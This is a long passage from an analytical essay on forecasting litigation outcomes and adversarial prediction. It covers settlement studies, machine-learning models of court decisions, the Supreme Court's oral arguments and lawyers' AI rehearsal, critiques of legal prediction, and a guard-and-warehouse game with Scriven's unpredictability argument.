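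The best evidence from a working court comes from Mexico City's labour court, which mainly hears claims from workers who say their employers fired them without legally required severance pay. The court receives more than 35,000 cases a year and concludes fewer than 30,000. In *Information and Bargaining through Agents*, Sadka, Seira and Woodruff (2018) built a calculator from the records of concluded cases and gave its predictions to a randomly chosen group of litigants. The sheet for the first group showed how likely each outcome was and how much the worker could expect to collect.

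Both sides had been too optimistic. In the first phase, the workers' side put its chance of winning at 79% on average, and the employers' lawyers put theirs at 68%. Those figures should add up to 100% but add up to 147%, a gap of 47 points in Priest and Klein's terms. The calculator's estimate of the workers' chance was 41%.

About 11% of cases settled on the day of the hearing with the calculator, compared with 6% without it. In the second phase, which covered first hearings in five sections of the court, the calculator raised the rate from 16% to about 20%, though chance could explain an increase of that size. Across both phases, the calculator raised the settlement rate by about 13 percentage points when the worker attended in person, but made almost no difference when only the worker's lawyer came, which was usual. The pattern was much the same three and a half years later, so the lawyers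 had apparently not passed the information on to their clients.

Priest and Klein's inequality treats each side as one person, but a lawyer and client can have different interests in settling. In Mexico City a private lawyer typically collects about $100 for filing a case and 30% of whatever the worker recovers. The lawyer has many cases and can wait, while the worker has one case and usually no job. A forecaster predicting whether a case will settle should therefore find out who on each side will see the evidence and who has to agree to the deal.

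In a third phase, Sadka and colleagues gave fired workers a calculator's predictions before they had hired a lawyer or sued. Within two months, 39% of the workers without the calculator had settled, and the calculator raised that share by about six percentage points. A database of lawsuits would leave out all these disputes.

The option of buying a forecast might lead the parties to settle without buying it. Joshua Gans's *Demand for Artificial Intelligence in Settlement Negotiations* models a party who can pay for a very accurate forecast. That party would show the other side a favourable forecast, so staying silent would reveal an unfavourable one. Because both sides know the forecast would become known either way, they settle and save the money. They do buy it if they start with different beliefs about the trial, because only the forecast itself can resolve that disagreement.

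Some judges have tried to encourage settlement in a similar way. Stiglitz describes how the federal appeals court in Washington began naming the judges on a case about two months before the argument, hoping that parties who could better predict the result would settle. Other federal appeals courts name the judges on the morning of the argument.

A shared forecast can produce a settlement even if it is wrong. Suppose both sides in the $1 million dispute use a tool that puts the plaintiff's chance of winning at 80%, when it is really 40%. They will settle for between $700,000 and $900,000, although with the right figure the defendant would have paid at most $500,000. Because the case settles, there will be no ruling to compare with the forecast. A high settlement rate among a tool's customers is therefore not evidence that its forecasts are accurate.

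### Stiglitz's test of the model

Researchers have usually tested Priest and Klein's model by checking whether each side wins about half of the cases that courts decide. Stiglitz points out that a mixture of certain wins and certain losses could also produce a 50% win rate, but would contradict the theory. A proper test depends on how likely each side was to win beforehand, so he used the probabilities from his Supreme Court model for the 2024–25 term.

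The results mostly fit the theory. Many of the forecast probabilities of reversal were around 50% or a little above, the average was about 65%, and very few cases looked like a sure loss for either side. The forecasts are consistent with a bell curve centred on 65% with a standard deviation of 15 points, which would put about 19 cases in 20 between 35% and 95%. Stiglitz attributes the tilt towards reversal to the justices' choice of cases. Among subjects with more than five cases, criminal procedure had the lowest average probability of reversal, at 54%. He suggests that someone facing prison will press a weak appeal that a company would drop.

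This result could have other explanations. A model that can't predict a case well will also give it a probability near the middle. Stiglitz's model may have produced probabilities that were too moderate, making cases look closer than they were. It also used the oral arguments, which take place long after most opportunities to settle. And the test included no abandoned or settled cases, so it can't show that those were any less close. Stiglitz proposes running a similar model on cases that ended in the appeals courts and comparing the two sets of probabilities, which would be a much stronger test.

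### Forecasts for 100,000 ordinary lawsuits

Lera, Firouzi and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation*, included settlement among the outcomes to forecast. They sampled 102,721 civil cases that began between 1996 and 2022 in the state and federal courts of 12 US states. The cases ranged from personal injury and employment to patents and bankruptcy, and produced 835,190 filings and orders. By their count, plaintiffs lost 44%, settled 34% and won 22%.

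Their model makes a new forecast at each filing, using only the record so far. A language model answers a fixed list of questions about the document, such as what kinds of parties are involved, how much money the plaintiff wants and whether a motion to dismiss is pending. It also writes a short summary. A program then finds the 10, 50 and 1,000 earlier cases that most resemble this one and records how often plaintiffs won them. These win rates were the most useful information the model had. The track records of the judge and the law firms bring the total to 98 features, which a set of decision trees uses to estimate the probabilities of a win, a loss and a settlement.

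To limit leakage, the researchers removed the document that ended each case and everything filed on or after its date. They also compared each new case only with cases that had ended before it began, and tested the model on the most recent fifth of the cases.

The model correctly predicted how the case would end at 61% of the filings in the test. Always predicting settlement, the most common outcome in the test, would have been correct for 45% of filings. Both figures are percentages of filings, so a case with 40 filings counts 40 times as much as a case with one, and the model's accuracy per case could be higher or lower.

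The model's most confident forecasts were much more accurate than its average. When it gave the plaintiff more than a 90% chance of winning, it was right 97% of the time, and when it gave more than a 90% chance of a loss, it was right 95% of the time. Only about one forecast in twenty was that confident, and the overall figure implies that the rest were right about 59% of the time. A litigation funder, which pays for other people's lawsuits in return for a share of the winnings, can look through hundreds of claims and back the few that are nearly certain to win. Someone with a single lawsuit will probably get a less confident forecast.

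A plaintiff whose case has a 95% chance of "loss" may still receive a settlement payment, because many people settle privately and then drop the suit, and the study counts those dismissals as losses for the plaintiff. Its recorded settlement rate of 34% is about half the rate that Lera and colleagues cite from earlier research on two federal districts.

The model also generalized poorly, with accuracy falling to 54% when the researchers trained it on some states and tested it on others. Lera and colleagues consider their results a lower bound on how predictable cases are, since better information could only improve the forecasts. A language model from late 2026 that read each file in full might well find signals that the 98 features miss, but it would still have only the public record.

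### Why the hardest cases stay hard

Lera and colleagues measure how hard a case is by the entropy of its forecast, −Σ p log p, where the p's are the three probabilities. Entropy is zero when one outcome is certain and reaches its maximum here, about 1.10, when all three are equally likely. A forecast of 70%, 20% and 10% has an entropy of about 0.80, close to the study's average.

They compared the full model with a basic version that lacked the text, the similar cases and the information about judges and lawyers. The extra information raised accuracy from 58% to 61%, and nearly all the gain came in the easier cases. They divided the filings into fifteen groups by entropy. In the easiest group, the two versions disagreed about only 3% of filings, and the full model was right in 90% of those disagreements. In the hardest group, they disagreed about 45% of filings, and the basic version was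 right slightly more often.

Part of this contrast arises because the researchers sorted the filings by the full model's own entropy. The easy group therefore contains the filings where the extra information had made that model confident, and the hard group contains the rest. The finding is still useful to someone who has a forecast. If a model has read the whole file and still gives three similar probabilities, paying for a few more facts about the judge is unlikely to change them much.

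A case might stay uncertain because the law leaves the question open, so that reasonable judges would disagree, or because the decisive facts are missing from the court record, for example when only one side has seen a damaging email. The study can't separate these two causes, and the difference matters to a litigant. Nobody yet has the answer to an open legal question, but someone who has seen the email can make a better forecast than any model trained on public files, and the other side may be able to obtain the email by demanding documents.

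Waiting for more filings doesn't make the outcome much clearer either. Average entropy rises from about 0.77 among the earliest documents to 0.88 among the latest, but only because the easier cases end sooner and drop out. Among cases that end up equally long, it stays between about 0.82 and 0.84 throughout.

Tort cases, such as personal injury claims, were the most predictable, and business, intellectual property and property disputes were the least. A company on either side also made a case harder to predict than an individual or a government did, even after the researchers allowed for the subject and the court. They suggest that companies may bring more complicated claims, have more at stake, or litigate more strategically, since those that are often in court can choose which disputes to take to judgment. The study doesn't test these explanations, but strategic litigation would be particularly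 hard for a learned predictor to handle, because the reasons behind it are unlikely to appear in the case file. For example, a company might settle a case it could win because a trial would reveal its pricing, or fight a case it will probably lose to discourage other claimants.

The settlement rates only partly fit Priest and Klein's model. About a quarter of the easiest filings came from cases that settled, compared with more than half at low to intermediate difficulty and about a third among the hardest. The model explains the fall among the hardest cases, where the two sides are more likely to disagree, but it implies that easy cases should settle most readily. Lera and colleagues think many of the easy cases had only one side taking part. A debtor who never answers the complaint loses by default, without bargaining. The pattern is also partly arithmetic, because a forecast with maximum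 entropy gives settlement a probability of one third by definition.

### Ending or moving a case before the ruling

Settlement needs both sides, but one side can sometimes end or relocate a case by itself.

New York City used to bar people with a licence to keep a handgun at home from taking it to a shooting range or second home outside the city. Gun owners challenged the rule and lost in the lower courts. In January 2019 the Supreme Court agreed to hear their case. The city then relaxed the rule, and the state changed its law. In April 2020, in *New York State Rifle & Pistol Association v. City of New York*, the Court held 6–3 that the challenge to the old rule was moot, meaning there was no longer a live dispute to decide.

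The Court also vacated the lower court's judgment. If a test counts every vacated judgment as a reversal, a forecast of victory for gun rights would therefore be scored as correct, although the justices had not ruled on gun rights. They ruled on them two years later in a different New York case, and the gun owners won. By then Justice Barrett had replaced Justice Ginsburg, so the city's countermove had postponed the question until the Court was less friendly to the city's side.

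In *Magner v. Gallagher*, the city of St Paul, Minnesota, gave up a case it had a good chance of winning. Landlords had sued the city over its enforcement of the housing code. They argued that a policy can violate the Fair Housing Act by harming minorities disproportionately, even if nobody intended to discriminate. St Paul asked the Supreme Court to reject that theory, and the Court agreed in November 2011 to hear the case. In February 2012, shortly before the argument, the city withdrew its appeal. Officials said they feared that a victory would damage civil rights enforcement across the country. The federal Justice Department, which also wanted to prevent the Court from deciding the question, had agreed to stay out of two whistleblower lawsuits against the city. The next case on the question settled in 2013, also shortly before argument. The Court ruled on the question in 2015 and upheld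 the theory 5–4.

A forecaster who considered only the legal arguments and the base rate would have favoured St Paul to win. To predict the withdrawal, the forecaster would have had to ask who else would suffer if the city won, and what they could offer the city.

Plaintiffs can also move a case to another court. Anastasia Wullschleger sued the pet food company Royal Canin in a Missouri state court over its prescription dog food. Her complaint included claims under federal law, which allowed the company to transfer the case to federal court. She then deleted those claims and asked to return to state court. In *Royal Canin U.S.A., Inc. v. Wullschleger* (2025), the Supreme Court held unanimously that the federal court lost jurisdiction once she amended the complaint. Stiglitz's model had predicted the opposite result. After this ruling, a plaintiff in her position can change the judge, the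 jury pool and the procedure by deleting the federal claims, unless the federal court has another basis for jurisdiction. A forecast based on the federal judge's record would then no longer apply. Lera and colleagues also found state cases more predictable than federal ones, so the forecaster may have to adjust the forecast's confidence too.

One way to allow for such moves is to split the forecast in two:

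P(the court rules for the plaintiff) = P(the court decides the question) × P(it rules for the plaintiff, if it decides)

The last term is a conditional forecast, meaning a forecast of one event assuming that another occurs. Suppose that early in 2019 someone thought there was a 70% chance that the Court would reach the New York gun owners' constitutional claim, and a 75% chance that the owners would win if it did. Multiplying the two gives about a 53% chance of a ruling in their favour.

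The two parts are not independent, because the more likely the gun owners were to win, the more reason the city had to change its rule. A forecaster who became more confident about the law and raised 75% to 90% might have to lower the chance that the Court would reach the question, say from 70% to 50%. The overall forecast would then fall to 45%, so better legal prospects for the challengers can make a ruling in their favour less likely.

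### What a model learns from decided cases

About two thirds of petitioners whose cases the Supreme Court hears go on to win, but the justices agree to hear only one or two of every hundred petitions. A new petition therefore has about a 1% chance of leading to a victory. A model trained only on decided cases is limited in the same way, because it estimates outcomes for cases like those, and most disputes are different.

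Selection can hide the importance of evidence as well as distort the base rate. Imagine 100 car accident claims with dashcam video. In 90 of them, the video clearly shows that the other driver was at fault, so the insurer pays. In the other ten, the video is blurred, the parties go to court, and the claimants win five. A model trained on the court's decisions would estimate that claimants with video win half the time. If all 100 claims had gone to court, the claimants would have won about 95.

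Suppose a new claimant with a clear video and a $40,000 claim consults this model. It gives her a 50% chance of winning, so she settles for $20,000, although people with similar videos have been getting close to the full amount. Her lawyer could check the model against thousands more court decisions and not find the error, because those cases would all have gone through the same selection.

The obvious remedy is to train the model on cases with every kind of ending, as Lera and colleagues did with settlements. Sadka and colleagues' calculator also covered cases that workers dropped or let expire. It predicted how much the worker would collect, which matters in Mexico City because more than half of the workers who won a judgment collected nothing.

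Even then, a sample of finished cases leaves out the slow ones. When Sadka and colleagues built their calculator in early 2016, 29% of the cases from 2011 and 2012 were still open. They thought this would hardly affect the predicted settlement amounts, since cases that settle almost always do so within two years. Leaving out open cases was a bigger concern for the other outcomes. They compared the finished cases with 956 unfinished ones and found the two groups similar in observable characteristics, though the strength of the evidence could still have differed. Lera and colleagues also used only finished cases. They found that harder cases last longer, so their sample probably makes litigation look somewhat more predictable than it is, especially among the most recent cases.

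Wider use of forecasts could make these samples even less representative. Stiglitz expects that as more parties settle because of predictions, courts will decide fewer cases and the models will have poorer data to learn from. He suggests that the models could eventually become so inaccurate that parties misjudge their chances and go to court more often, which would produce new rulings to train on.

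## Allowing for advocacy and new legal arguments

Once a case goes before a judge, each side hires a lawyer to influence the result. A forecaster needs to know how much difference the lawyers make, and whether a model trained on past cases would capture it. Win rates don't measure a lawyer's effect, because a trial lawyer who wins 80% of her cases may be very good or may turn down weak ones.

### Murder defendants in Philadelphia

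Philadelphia came close to running an experiment on how much a lawyer affects the outcome of a murder case. From April 1993, a court clerk logged people charged with murder who could not afford a lawyer, and every fifth one went to the city's public defenders. Judges appointed private lawyers for the rest. In *How Much Difference Does the Lawyer Make?*, Anderson and Heaton (2012) compared the outcomes for 3,157 defendants charged between 1994 and 2005. Because each defendant's place in the log determined the kind of lawyer, the two groups were similar in age, neighbourhood and criminal record.

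Many defendants later changed lawyers. Some found the money to hire their own, and the defenders had to give up cases in which they had once represented a witness. By the formal arraignment, 59% of the people first sent to the defenders had a defender, compared with 16% of those first sent to private lawyers. The first assignment therefore changed the type of lawyer for about 44 defendants in every 100. In the group first sent to private lawyers, 26.2% received life sentences, compared with 19.5% in the group first sent to the defenders. If the whole gap of 6.7 points came from those 44, the effect on each of them was 6.7 ÷ 0.44, or about 15 percentage points. After adjusting for the defendants' backgrounds and charges, Anderson and Heaton estimated an effect of 16 points.

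| Outcome | Average for defendants first assigned private lawyers | Estimated effect of having a public defender |
|---|---|---|
| Guilty of at least one charge | 80% | 4 points lower (easily chance) |
| Guilty of murder | 56.5% | 11 points lower |
| Life sentence | 26% | 16 points lower |
| Expected time in prison | 11 years | 2.6 years shorter |
| Pleaded guilty | 28% | 21 points higher |

The effect on murder convictions is less certain than it appears in the table. Without the adjustments it is only 5 points, which could well be chance, and with them it is barely statistically significant. The effect on life sentences is about the same with or without the adjustments.

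The private lawyers had little reason to prepare. They received a flat $1,333 if the case ended before trial or $2,000 if it went to trial, plus up to $400 for each day in court. The public defenders had salaries, worked in pairs and could call on investigators. Their clients pleaded guilty far more often, probably to lesser charges, so bargaining and preparation may explain more of the effect than skill at arguing in court. The gap is also unusually wide. Anderson and Heaton cite a study of federal courts in which public defenders reduced expected sentences by 16%, about half the reduction in Philadelphia.

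A learned predictor would probably have underestimated the effect. When Anderson and Heaton ignored the log and compared defendants by the lawyer they ended up with, adjusting for the same background facts, the chance of a life sentence was only about 5 points lower for those with a defender. A model trained on court records would produce roughly that figure, which is appropriate for predicting outcomes for people who already have a given kind of lawyer. But a defendant who wants to know what would happen if he switched needs a conditional forecast, and the 16-point figure is a better guide for that.

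### What the justices' questions give away

The Philadelphia lawyers had months to investigate and bargain, while a Supreme Court advocate usually has about half an hour to address nine justices who have already read the briefs. Stiglitz tested how much the oral argument adds to a forecast by training an otherwise identical model without it and running both models on the 2024–25 term.

The full model got 82% of cases right. The twin got 71%, slightly below the 73% for always predicting reversal. Most of the difference between the models came from the 15 cases in which the Court upheld the lower court's decision. The full model identified seven of these and the twin identified three. For votes, the full model was right 74% of the time and the twin 70%.

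The gap in case accuracy is six cases. If the two models disagreed about only those six, chance would produce such a one-sided result less than 2% of the time. If they disagreed about ten and the full model was right in eight, the figure would be about 5%. So the argument probably helps, but the exact size of the gain is uncertain.

The gain also varied by justice. Accuracy rose by ten points or more for Justices Sotomayor, Jackson and Gorsuch, and hardly changed for Kavanaugh, Barrett, Thomas and Alito. Without the argument, the model correctly predicted only about 55% of Gorsuch's votes. Stiglitz suggests that Gorsuch's views are harder to infer from the basic facts of a case, while Sotomayor and Jackson may be more open about their positions. Each justice cast only about 56 votes, so ten points is five or six votes, and another term could produce a different ranking.

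None of this shows that oral argument persuades anyone. Suppose a justice decides from the briefs to vote for the government, then questions the other side harder at argument. The transcript will help predict her vote even though the argument didn't affect it. Chief Justice Roberts once counted the questions in 28 cases and found that the side asked more questions lost 86% of the time. Now suppose another justice arrives undecided and a good answer persuades him. If his later questions become friendlier, the transcript will help predict his vote too. Comparing twin models can't distinguish the two justices. Doing so would require either a record of how they leaned before argument, which the Court doesn't publish, or a lottery that assigns advocates, like Philadelphia's.

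Legalytics' *When the Transcript Predicts the Opinion* scored 57 cases from the 2025–26 term on how closely the written opinion followed the issues and distinctions raised at oral argument, and the average was 88.55 out of 100. In one case, about where the government could prosecute a man for falsifying a document, the justices kept returning to whether the crime lay in the falsifying itself. The Court held that it did, so the trial belonged where he made the document. This evidence has the same limitation as the first kind, because the scores come from comparing each transcript with the finished opinion, which makes it easy to see in hindsight which exchanges mattered. Legalytics doesn't claim that argument changes votes, but someone who has to predict the grounds of a ruling as well as the winner could reasonably start with the question that several justices kept asking.

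A company deciding in September whether to settle a case that the Court will hear in November has no transcript yet, so the twin's 71% is a better guide than the 82% to what a model can do for it.

### Brown and other long shots

Lawyers sometimes win with an argument that courts have always rejected or never heard. Stiglitz gives the example of *Brown v. Board of Education*, the 1954 decision that ended legal segregation in public schools. The Court had accepted "separate but equal" facilities since *Plessy v. Ferguson* in 1896. Thurgood Marshall, who led the lawyers challenging segregation, doubted that he had the votes to overrule *Plessy*. Stiglitz thinks a predictive model would plausibly, even probably, have forecast that he would lose.

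That depends on what the model had to predict. If the question was whether the Court would overrule *Plessy*, 58 years of rulings suggested it wouldn't. But Marshall's organisation, the NAACP, had won a series of Supreme Court cases about segregated universities between 1938 and 1950, mostly by showing that the separate provision wasn't equal. A model that predicted winners from the parties and the subject might well have favoured him. Even a model that always predicted reversal would have been right in three of the four state cases combined in *Brown*, because the lower courts in those three had upheld segregation.

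The university cases were also part of a plan. The NAACP began with law schools and graduate schools, where inequality was easiest to prove, and each win made the next step look smaller. Its lawyers were changing the record that a forecaster would have had to use. Luck also played a part. Chief Justice Vinson died in September 1953, between the first and second arguments, and his successor, Earl Warren, brought the Court to a unanimous decision.

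*Brown* is also an unfair test because people remember it for having succeeded. If lawyers ask a court to abandon a settled rule in 100 cases and win five, a model that gives each case a 5% chance of success will predict a loss every time and miss all five winners. But it will be perfectly calibrated, with a Brier score of about 0.05. A forecaster who has *Brown* in mind and gives each case a 30% chance will have a worse score of 0.11.

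To improve on a flat 5% forecast, the forecaster needs signs that a particular challenge is more likely to succeed, such as a new judge, a run of partial wins, or an opinion in which a judge invites the challenge. There was a stronger sign in *Brown* in June 1953, when the Court ordered a second argument and asked the lawyers how it should end school segregation if it found the practice unconstitutional. That order was a good reason to raise the probability, regardless of the precedents.

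A lawsuit can be worth bringing even when it is unlikely to succeed. If a campaign group values a ruling at $100 million and has a 5% chance of winning it, the expected benefit is $5 million, which justifies spending $1 million on the case. For a single client who would gain $2 million from the same ruling, the expected benefit is only $100,000, so the case isn't worth bringing. Stiglitz worries that people who rely too heavily on predictions will bring fewer cases with a low chance of success, so the law will adapt more slowly. He expects much of the loss to be in minor cases, where a court decides that an old rule doesn't quite fit new facts, and nobody would notice that those cases were missing.

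### Testing models on later years

A model can also go out of date without anyone inventing a new argument. Researchers have often tested this on the European Court of Human Rights, which hears complaints against governments, because it publishes long, uniform judgments. In *Using machine learning to predict decisions of the European Court of Human Rights*, Medvedeva, Vols and Wieling (2020) trained models to predict whether the court had found a violation. The models' average accuracy across nine articles of the human rights convention was 75%. Accuracy fell to between 58% and 68%, depending on the periods, when the models were trained on earlier years and tested on later ones.

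A forecaster needs the lower figures, because a test that mixes the years lets a model learn from rulings made after the ones it has to predict. A buyer who saw only the 75% figure would have expected too much of the model, though some of the drop may have other causes, such as fewer cases to learn from.

Even the lower figures may be too high. An earlier study of the same court, by Aletras and colleagues, reported 79% accuracy. Pasquale and Cashwell (2018), in *Prediction, Persuasion, and the Jurisprudence of Behaviorism*, object that its model used the court's own summary of the facts, which appears in the same document as the ruling. Judges who write such a summary know who has won and can choose facts that support the result. This form of leakage could also inflate the percentages Medvedeva and colleagues report, because they too used published judgments, but it doesn't explain why accuracy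 fell on cases from later years.

One likely cause of drift is a change of judges. Medvedeva and colleagues reached 65% accuracy using only the judges' surnames. *The Judge Variable* (Zambrano, 2025) studied 18,937 French appeal court rulings on where children should live after their parents separate, an area in which the law gives judges a lot of freedom. Zambrano trained some models on a single judge's past rulings and one general model on rulings by many judges. The best single-judge models scored about 93% on F1, a measure that penalises both false alarms and misses, while the general model scored about 83% even though it had 20 to 100 times as much data. The single-judge models did not generalise to other judges.

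The 93% comes from the most successful models. Judges in different towns may also see different kinds of families, so the gap may not come entirely from the judges' personalities. Zambrano didn't test what happens when a judge leaves, but a model that gets much of its accuracy from knowing one judge's habits will probably lose that accuracy when she retires. Litigants offered such a forecast can ask how many of the training cases came from their judge and how recent those cases are.

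### Advocates who rehearse with AI

Lawyers have begun to use AI to prepare for judges' questions. Blackman wrote on The Volokh Conspiracy in April 2026 that many clearly do, though they may not admit it. He was commenting on an argument by Adam Unikowsky. Justice Alito had just drawn laughter by asking Unikowsky whether the Court should let Anthropic's model Claude decide the case.

In 2025 Unikowsky gave Claude Opus 4 the briefs and main precedents from a case he had argued and had it answer the questions the justices had asked him. He concluded that a robot lawyer would be an above-average Supreme Court advocate. Ho and Martin (2026), in *An AI Playground for the Courts*, found many of the answers plausible, although Claude sometimes missed the point of a question. Because the questions were fixed in advance, the experiment couldn't show whether Claude's answers would have led the justices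 in a better or worse direction.

The best-known example comes from the tariff case. Neal Katyal, who argued for the small businesses, said in a TED talk that he had spent a year building a system with a legal AI company and had trained it on 25 years of the justices' questions and opinions. By his account, it predicted Justice Gorsuch's question about the taxing power and Justice Kavanaugh's about embargoes. He said it also predicted Justice Barrett's question about licence fees "almost verbatim" a month ahead.

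In *Some Technical Questions About SCOTUS AI*, Greil (2026) asks how impressive this was. The licence fees had already come up in the lower court's opinion and in the government's brief, which was filed more than six weeks before the argument. Several justices pursued the subject, and forms of the word "license" occurred more than a hundred times. Katyal has not said how many questions the system predicted in total, how many of them the justices asked, or which ones his human colleagues had missed. Greil has an interest in the answers because he has built a competing tool, but a buyer would need to know them.

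Suppose a tool lists 400 possible questions, and the justices ask 80, of which 60 are on the list. The list included 75% of the questions asked, but 85% of it was wasted effort. If experienced colleagues playing the justices in a rehearsal also thought of 58 of the 60, the tool added two. Those two could still be worth having in a case about billions of dollars, and all 60 are useful to a lawyer who can't assemble such colleagues.

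This kind of forecast is also hard to score because advocates can act on it. An advocate who learns that a justice is worried about refunds can address that concern in her opening remarks. If that satisfies the justice, he doesn't ask about refunds, and the prediction that he would ask counts as a miss even though it helped her as intended.

### The dispute over legal prediction

Besides criticizing inflated accuracy figures, Pasquale and Cashwell argue that predictive models treat a judge as a device that turns inputs into outputs, when the point of a court is that people can give it reasons and get reasons back. A tenant who loses in court can read the judgment, look for mistakes and appeal, but a tenant whose lawyer declines her case because a program estimated a 10% chance of winning has no reasoning to dispute.

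They also expect the forecasts to affect the courts. Suppose judges in one city are biased against a certain group of tenants, who win 10% of their cases when they should win 50%. An accurate model will give the next such tenant a 10% chance of winning. Lawyers who trust it will stop taking these cases, so no appeal will correct the judges, and the model will stay accurate. Better technology doesn't solve this problem, because the harm comes from the forecast being right. The forecasts may also put pressure on judges. According to Stiglitz, Chief Justice Roberts said in March 2026 that ruling against an algorithm's confident prediction might take "a great deal of courage".

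The study that Pasquale and Cashwell criticise counted words and short phrases without regard to their meaning, and today's language models do much more than that. Pasquale and Cashwell's claim that prediction will freeze the law also remains untested. The closest evidence Stiglitz cites comes from online consumer contracts. Companies moved disputes over these contracts into private arbitration, and state courts then decided fewer such cases and the law developed less. Forecasts might not have the same effect, because they don't bind people as arbitration clauses do.

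Engstrom and Gelbach (2020), in *Legal Tech, Civil Procedure, and the Future of Adversarialism*, doubt that the forecasts will stay accurate once lawyers act on them. They imagine that judges in court A dismiss 60% of injury claims at an early stage, while judges in court B dismiss 20%. Defendants who learn this will try to have every case heard in A. Suppose each court had 100 claims and all of B's move to A. If the dismissal rates differed because of the judges, A will now dismiss 120 of the 200. But if B's claims were simply stronger, A will dismiss 60 of its old cases and 20 of the new ones, or 40% overall, and the defendants will have paid to move their cases for nothing. Both explanations fit the same historical percentages, so a defendant can't use a model trained only on those percentages to find out which is true. The extra cases would also slow A down, which matters to anyone who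 chose it for its speed.

The leading optimist is Benjamin Alarie, a Toronto law professor who co-founded a company that sells predictions about tax law. He looks forward to a "legal singularity", which Engstrom and Gelbach describe as the point when machines perfectly predict the outcome of cases before anyone files them. The results on later years make perfect prediction look unlikely, but the argument for using prediction doesn't depend on perfect accuracy.

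Most people who need to know the law never go to court. For example, the owner of a delivery firm may want to know whether her drivers count as employees before she files her tax return. At present she can guess or pay a lawyer for an opinion whose accuracy nobody has measured. A cheap forecast with a known error rate would help her obey the law and avoid a dispute, and it would most help people who can't afford a lawyer. Forecasts could also help reformers, because a field of law in which good models keep failing may need its rules rewritten. In the biased city, the same 10% that deters lawyers could be evidence for an appeal.

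Alarie's argument is strongest where courts have decided hundreds of similar cases under a stable rule, as they have on who counts as an employee. *Brown* was a very different kind of case. But people can influence the outcome of even a routine tax question. If the firm's owner can run the forecast as often as she likes, she can try different contracts until it predicts "contractor". She might then change how her drivers really work, or only the paperwork.

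## Facing an opponent who gains when the forecast fails

The owner of the delivery firm wants a favourable forecast and does not particularly care whether it is accurate. Burglars, poker players and enemy generals, however, lose when someone correctly forecasts their next move, so they try to be hard to predict. Game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on other people's decisions, shows how far they can succeed.

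### A game with two targets

Suppose a defender has two warehouses, A and B, but only one guard. Each night an attacker raids one warehouse without knowing where the guard is. He takes goods worth 3 from A or 1 from B if the warehouse is unguarded, and nothing if it is guarded. The defender loses whatever the attacker takes.

If she posted the guard at A every night, the attacker would notice and take 1 a night from B. If she always chose B, he would take 3 a night from A. She does better by varying the post at random. Let g be the probability that the guard is at A. A raid on A then brings in 3(1 − g) on average and a raid on B brings in g. The attacker will choose whichever is larger, so she wants the larger one to be as small as possible, which happens when they are equal:

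3(1 − g) = g, so g = 0.75

The attacker can reason in the same way. Let b be the probability that he raids B. The defender loses b on average if the guard is at A and 3(1 − b) if the guard is at B. These are equal when b is also 0.75. So he raids B 75% of the time, she guards A 75% of the time, and she loses 0.75 a night on average. This is a Nash equilibrium, which means neither can do better by changing strategy alone. The attacker mostly raids the poorer warehouse because the richer one usually has a guard.

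A learned predictor trained on several years of these raids would forecast a 75% chance that the raid hits B. The forecast is calibrated, and its expected Brier score of about 0.19 is better than the 0.25 from always forecasting 50%. Suppose the defender therefore posts the guard at B every night. At first the attacker still raids A on a quarter of nights and takes 3 each time, so the defender loses 0.75 a night, the same as before she used the forecast. Once he notices that A never has a guard, he raids it every night and she loses 3 a night. The share of raids on B falls from 75% to zero, a distribution shift that she caused by acting on the forecast.

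A forecast helps against an attacker who strays from the equilibrium. Suppose he raids B 90% of the time because it is closer to home. The defender can gain by guarding B more often, but the more she does so, the more she loses if he adapts.

| Share of nights guarding B | Average loss while he raids B 90% of the time | Average loss once he adapts |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 50% | 0.60 | 1.50 |
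| 100% | 0.30 | 3.00 |

The best place to post the guard depends on how much damage each raid would do as well as how likely it is. If the attacker raids B 60% of the time and A otherwise, the expected damage is 1.2 a night with the guard at B but only 0.6 with the guard at A, because a raid on A does three times as much damage as a raid on B. Guarding B is better only if the probability of a raid there is above 75%.

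### Scriven's argument and the reply

Randomizing hides the attacker's choice on any one night, but a forecaster can still predict the overall proportions. In *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior* (1965), the philosopher Michael Scriven argued for the stronger claim that nobody can rationally predict a person who wants to defy the prediction and can repeat the predictor's reasoning.

The argument applies to someone who cares more about surprising the predictor than about any difference between the options. The attacker is such a person if the defender guards whichever warehouse she predicts he will raid, since a predicted raid gets him nothing and an unpredicted one at least 1. Suppose he also knows everything she knows and has time to work out what follows from it. If her information implied that he would raid B, he would realize this and raid A, making the prediction false.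 The same goes for a prediction of A. Her information therefore can't lead her to a correct prediction, and keeping the prediction secret doesn't help, because he can work it out himself.

The forecaster might try to outwit her opponent by working out a prediction and then reversing it. But he can follow the same steps, including any further reversals, and reach her final answer. Scriven thought percentages were no safer. If someone forecasts that the attacker will raid B on 75% of nights, he can raid it on 25% instead.

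That last move would reduce the attacker's gains in the two-target game, because a defender who noticed it could guard A every night and lose only 0.25. An attacker who wants the goods more than he wants to embarrass a forecaster has no reason to depart from the equilibrium proportions, even if they are published and he reads them.

Lewis and Richardson (1966), in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability*, found that Scriven's argument tacitly assumes both the defender and the attacker can finish their calculations. To predict the attacker, the defender has to work through his reasoning, which includes his attempt to work through hers, so the more either calculates, the more the other has to. If she finishes and he runs out of time, he can't find out her prediction, and it is right. If she can't finish, she can only guess what he will do.

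Any attacker could face a defender with enough computing power to predict him, and any defender could face an attacker with enough to escape prediction. Scriven needs one attacker who can escape every possible defender. An attacker who could calculate without limit would qualify, but he could face a defender who could do the same. Unless Scriven's assumption is true, the two would calculate forever, and Lewis and Richardson don't accept that this is possible even in principle.

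The reply defeats the claim that such a person is unpredictable in principle, but it doesn't make a real opponent easy to predict. In practice, the difficulty depends on whether he can find out or reproduce the forecast while he still has time to change his plan. An attacker who must commit his men at noon is at a disadvantage against a defender who can move the guard at midnight. The forecaster's list should include the latest time for each move, which also shows who can react to whom.

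Scriven also noticed that a predictor with an unexplained method might work perfectly in a trial and fail afterwards. An opponent who knows about its record can look for a matching predictor and do the opposite of what it forecasts. Scriven's example was a thought experiment in 1965, but an opponent today may be able to buy the same forecasting software.

Someone with a secret advantage should therefore be careful about using it. Suppose an informant tells the defender each day which warehouse the attacker will raid. At equilibrium, 37.5% of raids fail anyway, so the attacker might blame bad luck for three failures in a row, which would happen by chance about 5% of the time. Five in a row would happen by chance less than 1% of the time, so he would probably suspect a leak. Using the tips on five ordinary nights saves the defender about 3.75. If both warehouses will hold 20 times their usual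 stock on one night next month, using the tip that night saves her 15. Scriven advises waiting for the large gain.

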